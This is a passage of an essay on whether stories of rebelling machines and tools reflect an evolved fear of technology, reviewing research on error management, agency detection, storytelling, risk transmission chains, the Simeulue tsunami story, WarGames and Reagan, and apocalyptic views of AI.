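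*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) considers an animal that sees something long and thin in a place with nine sticks for every snake. Its rule for when to jump uses a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as jumping needlessly, the animal should jump even when what it sees is five times as probable if the object is a stick as if it is a snake. But if snakes are rare and their bites are mild, the animal should ignore some real snakes.

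People do make lopsided errors of this kind. In the psychologist John Neuhoff's experiments with loudspeakers that moved on cables, listeners judged approaching sounds to be closer than receding sounds at the same distance. This mistake gives them extra time to get out of the way. Other errors are optimistic. Haselton and Nettle repeat an earlier argument that men overestimate women's sexual interest because ancestral men who erred in that direction missed fewer chances to have children.

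The theory could therefore predict enthusiasm for new tools as easily as fear of them. A hunter who distrusted the first spear-thrower he saw might have gone hungry while his neighbours ate. To derive fear from the theory, a supporter of the warning account would have to show that trusting a bad tool usually harmed our ancestors more than rejecting a good one. This is a problem for Andreessen, because he also thinks new technologies usually do far more good than harm. If that was true in prehistory as well, false alarms about new tools did a lot of harm, and natural selection would have worked against the fear whose purpose he describes.

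Cautious behaviour does not prove that somebody holds a distorted belief. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 people in Zurich that separated the two. A die roll set a hidden state to red one time in three and to blue otherwise. Each player saw a private hint that was right 60 percent of the time, then guessed the colour for money. In some sessions, a wrong guess cost twice as much if the state was red. Players in those sessions guessed red much more often, although they had no more reason than other players to think it likely.

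The team also tried to trigger an evolved bias by suggesting a hidden agent. In some sessions, the instructions described the payoffs under red as rewards and punishments that "we" would hand out. That wording had no detectable effect, but it was only one mild sentence on a screen, so this is weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist. The result about costs bears more directly on arguments over AI. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely can still want precautions because of the harm a mistake would do, and an observer who sees only the precautions may wrongly attribute them to an evolved fear.

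### When the danger doesn't go away

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) showed in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* that animals in a more dangerous place often should not be quicker to flee. The standard model also seems to imply that they should, but it covers a single decision, and animals make many in a row.

In Trimmer and colleagues' version, an animal uses one unit of stored energy each round and gains two if it forages. It dies if its reserves reach zero or if it forages while a predator is present, and it must build up ten units before it can breed. As they raised the chance of a predator in each round from 5 to 20 percent, the best strategy was to flee only at stronger signs of danger. An animal that flees is hungrier in the next round and faces the same chance of meeting a predator, so where predators are common, it would risk starving if it ran from every rustle.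 Where they are rare, it can run and make up the lost meal later.

The familiar prediction holds again if the danger is likely to pass soon, since the animal can wait it out, or if fleeing doesn't use up its reserves. When the team added an unavoidable risk of death, such as disease, the best level of wariness first rose with the number of predators and then fell. These results come from mathematics and simulation. Some evidence from live animals supports them, including an experiment in which cichlid fish from high-risk conditions reacted less to alarm cues than fish from safer ones, but Trimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence as a whole is mixed.

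Despite the criticism, the rule still holds for a single decision whose consequences are known. But living among many dangers doesn't mean our ancestors must have evolved to be fearful. People who worked with fire and sharp stone every day may have done best by carrying on with their work.

Experience also changes how easily an alarm goes off. Nesse describes how animals stop reacting to a cue that has repeatedly proved harmless and become more ready to flee after each narrow escape. If fear of machines works the same way, natural selection supplied only an adjustable alarm. How easily a machine sets it off would depend on what has happened to a person, and perhaps on what other people have told her.

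### Agents in the bushes

A sensitive alarm could explain why people are wary of things that might hurt them, but not why the grinding stones in the *Popol Vuh* talk and hold a grudge. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie's theory of religion offers a partial explanation. As *Religion and Morality* summarises it, mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was a worse error for our ancestors than the reverse. Selection should therefore have left people quick to find living, purposeful beings in unclear sights and sounds, and the faces they see in clouds would be a by-product. The psychologist Justin Barrett called the proposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device.

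People do see agents that aren't there. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites the classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched a short animation of moving shapes treated the shapes as beings with intentions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, which applies the idea to chatbots, describes a study in which people reported letters or faces in images of pure noise more than a third of the time. But the experimenters had suggested that letters or faces might be there, so expectation may explain much of the result.

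Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, directly tested the effect of expectation. Their 74 participants watched two-second animations of white dots and said whether the dots formed a walking person. Half the animations contained a walker, half contained the same dots scrambled, and extra moving dots made the task harder in all of them. The researchers told one group to expect a walker 75 percent of the time and the other group 25 percent. The first group said yes more readily, and the gap was widest when the display was most cluttered.

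More clutter also made people less willing overall to report a walker, whereas a device that over-detects agents in unclear conditions should have made them more willing. Szymanek and colleagues favour a rival theory, in which people wrongly perceive agents when they already expect them and can't see or hear well. Their experiment is a limited test of Guthrie's idea because participants were in no danger. Missing a walker was about as harmful as reporting one that wasn't there, and Guthrie's argument depends on one error being more harmful than the other. The effect of expectation also disappeared among 26 participants who had guessed the purpose of the study.

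Under the rival theory, the stories would help produce the experience that supposedly gave rise to them. A child who has grown up with tales of tool specters expects one in a dark alley, and so is more likely to think they hear one move.

Neither theory alone explains the rebellion. People who treat a broom as an agent can just as easily imagine a loyal broom, and eighteenth-century Japanese comic books include plenty of friendly tools. A woman who grinds maize every morning knows what her grinding stone is, so she isn't making the mistake Guthrie described, of missing a predator because the signs were unclear.

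### Matter that thinks

The psychologist Iris Berent also tries to explain the hostility in *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, a 2020 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times. She writes that people expect a ball to move only when something touches it, and a person to move because of their wants and beliefs. Berent argues that, deep down, people therefore treat mind and matter as entirely separate, even if they have learned that brains do the thinking. A robot or a golem breaks this division because it is matter that behaves as if it had a mind.

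People can't tolerate the contradiction for long. In Berent's account, they resolve it by attributing an immaterial mind and a will of its own to the machine. The mixture of mind and matter also frightens them. They mistake this fear for evidence that the machine is dangerous, and so they imagine that it will rebel.

If this proposal is right, the fear of robots is a by-product, which would defeat Andreessen's second premise. The premise would also fail on another by-product account, in which people project primate dominance struggles onto machines.

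Berent has better evidence for the start of her argument than for the end. She cites extensive testing in all kinds of societies as evidence that people intuitively see thinking as free of the limits on matter. For the steps from contradiction to fear and from fear to rebellion, she relies on *Frankenstein*, the golem and zombies, the stories her proposal is supposed to explain. She also writes that the golem "predictably" rebelled, but the golems in the early stories never do. Few owners seem to fear her modern examples, the voice assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

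Researchers could test the later steps by measuring how firmly people separate minds from bodies and whether those who do so most firmly also fear capable robots the most. They would need to compare this fear with fear of something equally capable and unfamiliar that doesn't break the division between minds and bodies, such as an unknown animal. Otherwise they might only be measuring a dislike of strange things.

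Berent concedes that her explanation doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible. Separately, she saw no sign of one coming because AI was so weak at the time. For example, when users asked Siri for restaurants other than McDonald's, it listed McDonald's restaurants. That reason is much less reassuring now, but her psychological proposal doesn't depend on it.

### What a good storyteller is worth

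Natural selection may also have shaped storytelling itself, in which case the fear in rebellion stories could help them teach. Scalise Sugiyama (2017) argues in *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* that hunter-gatherers use stories to teach. They need more detailed knowledge of plants, animals, weather and routes than anyone can learn first-hand by early adulthood, and those who lack it risk starvation, exposure or attack by predators. Several anthropologists had reported that foragers rarely teach, but she thinks many of them missed the teaching because they were looking for something like a classroom.

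Much of Scalise Sugiyama's evidence comes from how people perform stories. Tellers face their listeners, vary their pitch and pace, mime the characters and repeat themselves, much as adults do when they show something to an infant. Among the Crow of North America, the audience had to answer "yes" every sentence or two, and when nobody answered, the storyteller concluded that they were all asleep and stopped. These techniques hold attention, but storytellers need attention even when they are only entertaining. The practical content of some tales is stronger evidence for her case. Hunters in many societies learn about animal behaviour from one another's accounts of the day's hunt and can use that knowledge the next morning.

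In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) looked for benefits to storytellers and to the people around them. They worked with the Agta, who live mostly by fishing, hunting and gathering on the island of Luzon in the Philippines. They asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers, and had 290 people decide in private how much rice to keep and how much to give to camp-mates. People gave more in camps with a larger share of storyteller nominations. Each extra percentage point in that share went with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in the share of rice given away.

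The Agta also wanted to live with good storytellers. A reputation for storytelling nearly doubled the odds that others would choose someone as a future camp-mate (odds ratio 1.95), while a reputation for fishing raised them by half. Skilled storytellers had an average of 0.53 more living children than less skilled ones, after adjusting for age, sex and camp. The confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 0.96, so the true advantage could be quite small.

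Smith and colleagues call their findings "largely correlational". More cooperative camps may tell more stories because people there already get on well. Parents of large families may also become good storytellers through practice, which would explain why better storytellers have more children even if the stories bring no benefit.

The subjects of the stories matter more here than the number of children the storytellers had. Four tales that Agta elders told the team are about cooperation and equality. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who will light the sky, prove equally strong, and agree to take the day and the night in turn. In another, a monkey and his friends lure a giant into a cave where they have hidden bees' and ants' nests. The team also sorted 89 stories from seven forager societies, and about 70 percent dealt with social behaviour. So if storytelling evolved to serve a function,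 the best evidence suggests it was getting people to live together. The *Popol Vuh* story of the wooden people, who starve their dogs and forget their gods, would teach that kind of lesson well, whether or not its listeners feared their tools.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that most of the arts evolved to do anything. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he compared music to cheesecake. People enjoy cheesecake because their ancestors did better if they liked fat and sugar, not because they evolved a taste for cheesecake itself. Stories may likewise combine danger, sex and gossip, which people already had good reason to notice. Pinker was less dismissive of fiction than of music, and allowed that people may learn from fiction how to handle predicaments they haven't met yet, as chess players learn from old games.

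The Agta findings don't decide between these views, since a camp could value a good storyteller, like a good cook, for the pleasure they give. If stories exist only for pleasure, a rebellion story needs no purpose beyond its thrill. Storytellers may have made familiar kitchen tools attack their owners simply because it shocks listeners.

### A fear of new tools

Before biologists accept a trait as an adaptation, they look for special design, meaning features that suit the trait to a particular job and would be an odd coincidence otherwise. They also want evidence that doing this job helped ancestors survive or reproduce in the conditions of their time, and they try to rule out other explanations. The University of Basel's *From just-so stories to evicence*, a teaching text by Fabian Müller, adds that the trait must have varied between individuals, that the variation must have been inherited,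 and that selection must have acted on it. Without such evidence, a proposed use for a trait shows only how it could have evolved.

Müller argues that, by this standard, even the bias towards false alarms isn't an adaptation in itself. He calls it a pattern that selection tends to produce wherever one error does more harm than the other. Particular alarm systems can be adaptations, and the fear of snakes is a strong candidate. Infants as young as eight months pick out snakes faster than neutral objects. Primates have brain circuits that respond more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, and the lemurs of Madagascar, which evolved without venomous snakes, see less well than primates that evolved alongside such snakes.

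Müller also reports that the human fear system does not react in the same way to guns and electrical outlets, although these kill more people. This is a problem for the warning account, because an evolved fear of technology should apply to dangerous technologies like these. A defender could answer that the fear responds to new technologies and that people have got used to guns and outlets, but would then need evidence of a special response to new machines, comparable to the infants' response to snakes.

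The older rebellion stories aren't evidence of an evolved fear of risky inventions, since most of their tools are familiar and work properly. A mental system for detecting such inventions ought to have produced stories in which people learn to test a device before they trust it.

The prehistoric record makes an evolved fear of new technology even harder to believe. Early humans made much the same stone hand axes for more than a million years. At 25 years to a generation, that is over 40,000 generations, and in nearly all of them people would have seen no new kinds of tool in their lifetimes. Natural selection can't favour a fear of things that hardly anyone encounters. For such a fear to evolve, people would have had to encounter new tools often, and the tools would have had to injure many of their users. Fearful people would also have had to leave more children than bold ones, despite going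 without the new tools that worked.

Tools did change faster in the last hundred thousand years or so, as people took up bows, nets and poisons, so selection had some time to act on the consequences. But most of the danger from an unfamiliar bow came from the stranger holding it, and a fear of armed strangers would have protected people without a separate fear of bows. Fire, Andreessen's example, is old and dangerous enough to have shaped human fears. But it still burns people who have long used it, so selection would have favoured a fear of burns rather than a fear of new things.

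A general wariness of unfamiliar things is more plausible. Rats, for instance, nibble a strange food before eating much of it. If people inherited a similar caution about food, places and strangers, it could easily extend to unfamiliar machines as a by-product. But that fear would fade with use, as the fear of lifts and railways has for most people, and it wouldn't explain why people imagine that a machine wants revenge.

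The hardest test for the warning account is ruling out rival explanations. Expecting hidden agents, discomfort with the idea that matter can think, a liking for thrills and a need to teach good manners could each produce some rebellion stories, even if evolution never selected for a fear of technology. These explanations can also work together, and nobody has shown that they leave anything for an evolved fear of inventions to explain.

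The warning account is more promising as a claim about culture. A community can take up or drop a story within a lifetime, so people could have learned to fear a new furnace or medicine long before natural selection had any effect. This would require that listeners remembered warnings and passed them on, which psychologists can study in experiments, and that the warnings protected some of them from harm.

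## Do warnings spread better than good news, and do they protect people?

Stories of danger may survive because people readily believe, remember and repeat them, or because people who heed them come to less harm than those who never heard them. A story can spread without protecting anyone. For generations, parents have warned that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, which is false, and believing it has not helped anyone live longer. It is also much harder to test whether a story protects people than whether it spreads.

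### Believing bad news

A fair test of whether people believe warnings more readily has to change only the wording of a fact. In an invented example, a speaker could say that 3 in 100 people who take up a sport get hurt, or that 97 in 100 enjoy it unharmed. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded ten facts both ways and asked unpaid American volunteers to rate how true each statement seemed, from 1 to 7. Nobody saw both versions of the same fact. A first group of 202 people rated the hazard statements 4.74 on average and the benefit statements 4.34. In a second group of 977, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

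Fessler and colleagues explain the gap by applying the smoke-detector principle to what people hear from others. They also expected the gap to be wider among people who think the world is dangerous. It was, but the link was very weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.08), and they acknowledge that believing warnings may instead make people see the world as dangerous.

The researchers then looked for the same imbalance in the beliefs of whole cultures. Students who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each of 220 urban legends described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. They saw a hazard in 78 percent of their judgements and a benefit in 24 percent. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards had a more modest lead, at 62 percent to 42. Unlike a list of rebellion stories, this count includes helpful spirits as well as harmful ones.

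The study defined urban legends as untrue accounts, so the hazards they described must have spread without being real. Fessler and colleagues describe how hearing of many dangers could make people feel more vulnerable, and so more ready to believe the next warning and pass it on. A community could become steadily more fearful even though the danger around it had not changed.

### What the teller gains

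People who pass on a warning may also seem more competent. Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, showed Americans pairs of almost identical texts about an Amazon trek, a computer program and a wildebeest stew. One text in each pair mentioned a danger, such as leeches or damage to the hard disk, and the other had a neutral sentence instead. Among the 111 participants who spent long enough reading, 73 percent thought the author who mentioned the leeches was more competent. The figures were 69 percent for the program and 56 percent for the stew.

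Boyer and Parren compared these figures with a chance level of one in three, because participants could also answer "don't know". Hardly anyone did, so one in two is a fairer comparison. The results for the trek and the program pass that test easily, but the result for the stew narrowly fails. In a second study of 129 people, the other author mentioned a drawback that wasn't dangerous, such as a complicated manual. The author who warned of danger still won all three comparisons, this time by clear margins, so the effect isn't just a preference for negative remarks.

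The effect of a warning depends on readers having another writer to compare. When 69 participants read the texts one after the other, they rated the first text they saw as equally useful whether or not it contained a warning. Participants in the last study also found the writers who warned less pleasant. The dangers were trivial, since at worst the stew would turn bitter. Boyer and Parren expect a stronger effect with serious threats but haven't shown one.

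They also speculate that people rarely test warnings, so someone who gives a false one can keep the reputation they gained from it. For example, as long as the children stay away from the pond, nobody finds out that their parents' warning about a creature in it was false.

### What people choose to pass on

In *Origins of sinister rumors*, Blaine and Boyer (2018) studied what people pass on when they don't have to rely on memory. According to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that often writes about health scares, they wrote short descriptions of a hair dye, running shoes and an acne medicine. Each description contained two sentences about a danger, two about some other drawback and four neutral ones. Twenty-five paid volunteers chose the seven sentences most worth sharing, the next 25 chose six of those seven, and so on for five rounds.

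The sentences about danger lasted longest, even when the text called the danger rare or put its probability at 2 percent. When the team added good news about something that worked 95 percent of the time, the danger still lasted longer, but only slightly. Asked which sentences they would like to know more about, volunteers picked the unlikely danger 63 percent of the time, other drawbacks 38 percent and the likely benefit 34 percent. *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, from Washington University in St. Louis, calls the result for unlikely dangers surprising, because people might have evolved to share whatever is most useful. If warnings about improbable dangers spread this well, a warning's popularity is weak evidence of how probable the danger is.

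In the same year, Boyer and Parren also co-wrote a paper with nearly the opposite result. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) describes six online studies in the United States. In the first two, participants more often chose to pass on pleasant, calm stories than upsetting ones about threats and social relationships. The team concluded that no major theory of transmission easily explains the findings. One possible reason for the difference is that a shopper wants to hear about a rash from hair dye, whereas someone telling a friend a story may want to keep the friend in a good mood.

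Bad news doesn't consistently do better in larger samples from outside the laboratory either. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that positive ones were more likely than negative ones to make the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Articles that evoked strong awe, anger or anxiety also did better, while sad ones did worse. A good rebellion story causes plenty of anxiety and often some awe, so it could be shared widely without teaching anyone anything. In another experiment, Swedes who could choose between news stories about schools also preferred the positive ones, although the researchers had predicted the reverse.

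The posts people say they want to share may still differ from the posts that spread. In three experiments in *Do People Prefer to Share Political Information That Boosts Their Ingroup*, 609 American partisans preferred posts that praised their own party to posts that attacked the other one, although attacks tend to do better online.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up different steps in passing on a story. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) separately reviews the research on choosing what to hear, remembering it and choosing what to repeat. Threats catch people's attention. But when Stubbersfield and two colleagues had people rank headlines of urban legends by how much they wanted to read them, headlines about threats did no better than headlines about social relationships. When people retold the legends from memory, they remembered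 the social content better than the content about survival.

That last result matters for rebellion stories because they contain so much social content. In the *Popol Vuh*, dogs complain about being beaten. In the Japanese tale, tools are thrown into an alley after loyal service, and in *Frankenstein*, the creature is abandoned by the man who made him. People may remember these stories as much for the quarrels as for the danger.

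### Retelling a danger

In a transmission chain, each person passes a message to the next, as in the game of telephone. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 such chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, then discussed the chemical with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

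Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. Statements that made triclosan sound harmful disappeared more slowly than those that made it sound safe, so as the messages got shorter, a larger share of their content was alarming.

The speakers' own opinions explain part of this. Most people played up the harms, but some played up the benefits, and those who thought triclosan riskier tended to make the message more negative. Listeners then moved towards what they heard. On a scale where 0 means no risk and 1 the highest risk, Moussaïd and colleagues describe the change as

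new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (message − old opinion),

where the message's value is the share of its positive and negative statements that are negative. They estimated *s* at 0.45. A woman who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative moves to 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 0.58. She then passes on a slightly more worried version than she would have done before.

When the team simulated longer chains, repeated retelling pushed messages to an extreme in whichever direction the people already leaned. To match the real chains, they gave the simulated people an average starting opinion of 0.65, so the group was already worried. A group that trusted the chemical would have made the message more reassuring. These results can therefore be explained without a special human appetite for threats. If the same is true of stories, people will make their machine stories darker with each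 telling if they distrust machines, and friendlier if they like them. Japan's stories of tool specters may have become friendlier in this way.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared seven chains of people passing on information about nuclear energy, a subject people dread, with seven about food additives, which they dread less. The 154 participants were mostly in their early twenties. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Of the positive and negative statements that people wrote, an average of 74 percent were negative for nuclear energy and 65 percent for food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that negativity grows faster when people dread the subject. Their evidence for this is thin, because a direct test found no significant difference between the two subjects in how negativity changed along the chains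 (p = 0.62).

Jagiello and Hills split each chain in two at the sixth place. One participant received only the message passed down the chain, and another also received the original balanced articles. The articles made the next message fuller and more accurate but not detectably less negative. With only seven chains for each subject, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in negativity. People who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less. Jagiello and Hills also note that their participants had probably heard about nuclear power long before the study, and they recommend repeating the study with invented risks.

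Stories show a similar pattern. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story with good, bad and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people increasingly retold the ambiguous events as bad. Participants who felt anxious did this no more than the others, although the team had expected them to. In 2021, team member Nicolas Fay and other colleagues ran a follow-up with 425 people in different social settings. Bad events again survived better, but the difference was smaller when people were more closely connected to their audience. A villager telling a story to her neighbours may therefore make it less negative than a stranger online would.

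People can even prefer reassurance when a warning would call for action. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a game in which a "disaster" might strike and connected players could signal danger or safety to each other. Safety signals spread faster than danger signals, including when a disaster was coming. In a follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, players played several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings reached more people in later rounds. Experience with the game seems to have made players more willing to act on a warning and pass it on.

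### The wave of 1907

The best-known case of a story that saved lives comes from Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the west coast of Sumatra. In January 1907, an earthquake shook the island and a tsunami killed many of its people. The survivors called the wave *smong* and told their children about it. In the usual version, the ground shook hard, the sea drew back, and people went out to collect the stranded fish. Then the water returned and drowned them. Children learned to run to the hills after a strong earthquake, without waiting to see what the sea did.

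On 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck close to Simeulue. *Smong: How an Oral History Saved Thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (2006), by the geologist Brian McAdoo and colleagues, describes what followed. At Langi, in the north, waves more than ten metres high arrived less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. An official warning system that needed 15 minutes would have been useless there. But the islanders had already run uphill. Everyone the team interviewed knew about the wave of 1907 and what to do. Only about seven of the 78,000 people on Simeulue died, while elsewhere in Indonesia, mostly on the coast of mainland Aceh, more than 160,000 people died or went missing.

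The comparison with the mainland probably overstates how much the story helped. Waves in the more populous south of Simeulue averaged about three metres, much lower than those on the worst-hit mainland coasts, and many villages are close to hills. The interviewers could also speak only to survivors. Even so, whole villages escaped within minutes, which is hard to explain unless people already knew to run.

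The 2007 tsunami in the Solomon Islands allows a closer comparison, because people with and without such a tradition lived on the same island. The tsunami killed 52 people. McAdoo and other colleagues reported that long-established islanders recognised the signs and moved inland, while immigrants from Kiribati, who had no such tradition, died in disproportionate numbers. The immigrants' villages may also have been more exposed, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

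Simeulue's story was useful because it was based on a real event, described a sign that anyone could recognise, and explained exactly what to do. False alarms also did little harm, since people who ran to a hill after an ordinary earthquake lost only an hour or two.

The Simeulue story saved thousands of people in 2004, but even this case doesn't fully support the claim that protective stories survive because they protect people. No comparable wave reached the island between 1907 and 2004, so the lives saved in 2004 can't explain why islanders kept telling the story for the 97 years before. They presumably told it to remember the dead, because smaller earthquakes reminded them of it, or because it was a gripping story for children.

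### Could anyone use a rebellion story this way?

None of the rebellion stories is based on a real revolt of tools. The Huarochirí chapter might preserve a memory of an earthquake, since earthquakes do knock rocks together and move heavy grinding stones. That is only a guess, and the chapter contains nothing listeners could act on.

Stories about losing control of a servant are better at showing what warning signs to look for and what to do about them. The golem of Chełm's owner can see it growing and knows the remedy. Before starting the pestle, the apprentice needed only to learn how to stop it. The *Popol Vuh* also gives clear instructions, to pray more and feed the dog, but following them would not make tools such as griddles safer.

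The modern stories are weaker guides. Victor Frankenstein sees no sign that would give him a reason to stop before his creature comes to life, and neither *Frankenstein* nor *R.U.R.* makes clear what the makers should have done differently. The Erewhonians have a clear remedy, but the sign of danger they rely on applies to a watch as much as to a weapon, and a false alarm does them far more harm than a wasted hour on a hill. In the first *Terminator* film, the people who finally understand the danger can act on it only by sending someone back in time.

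These stories might still protect people less directly, by making them generally more careful or readier for trouble. The best-known evidence for this comes from horror films. *Pandemic practice*, a 2021 paper by the behavioural scientist Coltan Scrivner and colleagues, reports an April 2020 survey that asked 310 Americans about their taste in films and how they were coping early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Horror fans reported less psychological distress than other people. So did fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the end of the world, who also said they had felt better prepared.

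The survey can't show that the films did this. People who are hard to upset may both enjoy horror and cope well with a pandemic, and the team adjusted for only some differences in personality. Participants reported their own preparedness, and nobody checked whether they had avoided infection or stocked their cupboards sensibly. If the films did help, it may have been by giving viewers practice at being frightened, in which case a ghost story would help as much as a story about robots.

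### Two films and a president

Fiction can also protect people by reaching someone with the power to act. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing and tries to launch real missiles. It is more like the apprentice's pestle than the Terminator, because it endangers people by continuing a task rather than out of hostility.

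Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David that June. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), he asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

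The film probably sped this up, but it was not the only influence. In the summer of 1983, news broke that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Experts had also been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s, and Kaplan reports that one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. So in this case a story conveyed a well-founded warning to a president who had not taken it in before.

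The directive also dealt with only half the plot, since it aimed to keep intruders out of computers and had little to do with computers that carry on when their operators want them to stop. Even a useful alarm can lead to a response that people later want to undo. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, influence over civilian computers, and Congress curbed that influence in 1987.

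In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. People often cite it as proof that frightening fiction can change policy, although no machine rebels in it. Reagan saw it a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. People later said that his administration had sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

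Reagan had already said in 1982, the year before *The Day After* was broadcast, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The 1987 missile treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted one. Surveys around the broadcast found little change in what Americans thought about arms policy. The film showed the danger vividly but not what to do about it. Campaigners against new missiles took it as support for their cause, while Reagan concluded in his diary that America needed a strong deterrent as well as peace.

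### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether rebellion stories spread better than other stories about tools, or whether they protect the people who hear them. In the closest experiments on technology, people passed messages about nuclear power and an antibacterial chemical along a chain, but those messages had no plot and described no rebellion. Researchers have studied how fiction affects opinions about AI, but a change of opinion doesn't necessarily protect anyone from harm. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment from August 2026, news coverage that stressed the risks of using generative AI for health advice made participants think it was riskier, but that result doesn't show whether they became better at spotting bad advice.

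The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could write four versions of a tale about a household machine, in which the machine is either new or familiar and either attacks its owner or rescues her. They could pass each version along many chains of people, with each person retelling it to the next, and see which details survive. If the attack survives but people soon forget that the machine was new, they are passing the story on as a thriller rather than as a warning about inventions. To test whether the warning protects people, the researchers could give listeners an unfamiliar device with a hidden but harmless fault. The warning would count as protective only if people who heard about the attack found the fault more often than people who heard about the rescue, without also refusing to use devices that work.

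## How much do the stories owe to particular religions and cultures?

People who already distrust a subject tend to make a message about it darker as they pass it on, so a culture's older beliefs could affect its stories about machines. Several scholars think Western stories about AI owe much to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and others think they owe more to slavery. If the fear of rebellious machines comes mainly from one tradition, people who grew up in other traditions should feel less of it, and researchers can check this with surveys.

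### Heaven in a computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, began with two writers who look forward to intelligent machines, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In popular books, they predicted that machines would soon become far more intelligent than people, and that people could then live forever by *uploading* their minds (copying them into computers).

Geraci (2008) argued in *Apocalyptic AI* that these predictions share three elements with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a universe divided into two opposed parts and a history that ends in two stages. Geraci (2010), in *The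 Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, makes a fuller comparison that also includes the resurrection of the dead and the certainty that all this will happen.

| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided universe | Good against evil | Mind against body, software against hardware |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | Minds learn slowly, forget, and die with their bodies |
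| New world | God's kingdom | A universe full of thinking machines |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds in robots or virtual worlds |
| Resurrection | God raises the dead | Computers simulate the dead as near-perfect replicas |
| Two-stage ending | Jesus reigns for a thousand years, then comes the New Jerusalem | Machines create a paradise on Earth, then replace biological life |
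| Certainty | God has planned it | Evolution and faster computers make it inevitable |

The resemblance is striking, and Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest". But people who had never read the Book of Revelation might also dislike ageing and death and hope for a world without them. The two-stage ending is better evidence of borrowing, because it is the sort of odd detail folklorists use to trace a tale. Even so, Moravec could have reached it by asking what robots would do before and after they surpassed people.

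The likeness also has little to do with rebellion. Moravec thought that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and would soon go out of production. Novelists reintroduced the threat. Geraci describes how Charles Stross gave his superintelligent machines a selfish streak and had some of them use uploaded human minds as money. A novelist needs something to go wrong, so a hostile machine in a novel doesn't require a religious explanation.

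In an excerpt from his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* published by ThePrint, Geraci writes that most Hollywood films called apocalyptic deal with the end of the world but not with the better world that believers expect to follow. *Terminator*, for example, has the catastrophe without the paradise. Geraci's account therefore explains Kurzweil's predictions much better than it explains stories about machines that turn on people.

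### A definition with insertions

*Millenarianism* is the belief that a coming upheaval will replace the present order with a new one. Geraci and Robinson describe a clear example, the Panacea Society. From 1919 its members, mostly wealthy single women and widows, bought houses in the English town of Bedford, which they believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. They thought their leader, Mabel Barltrop, was a daughter of God. The last member died in 2012, still expecting to live in Bedford forever with Jesus and the seventy or so members who had died before her.

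Andreessen thinks people who warn of extinction by AI belong to a millenarian movement. To support this, he quotes a definition of millenarianism from Wikipedia and inserts AI terms in brackets.

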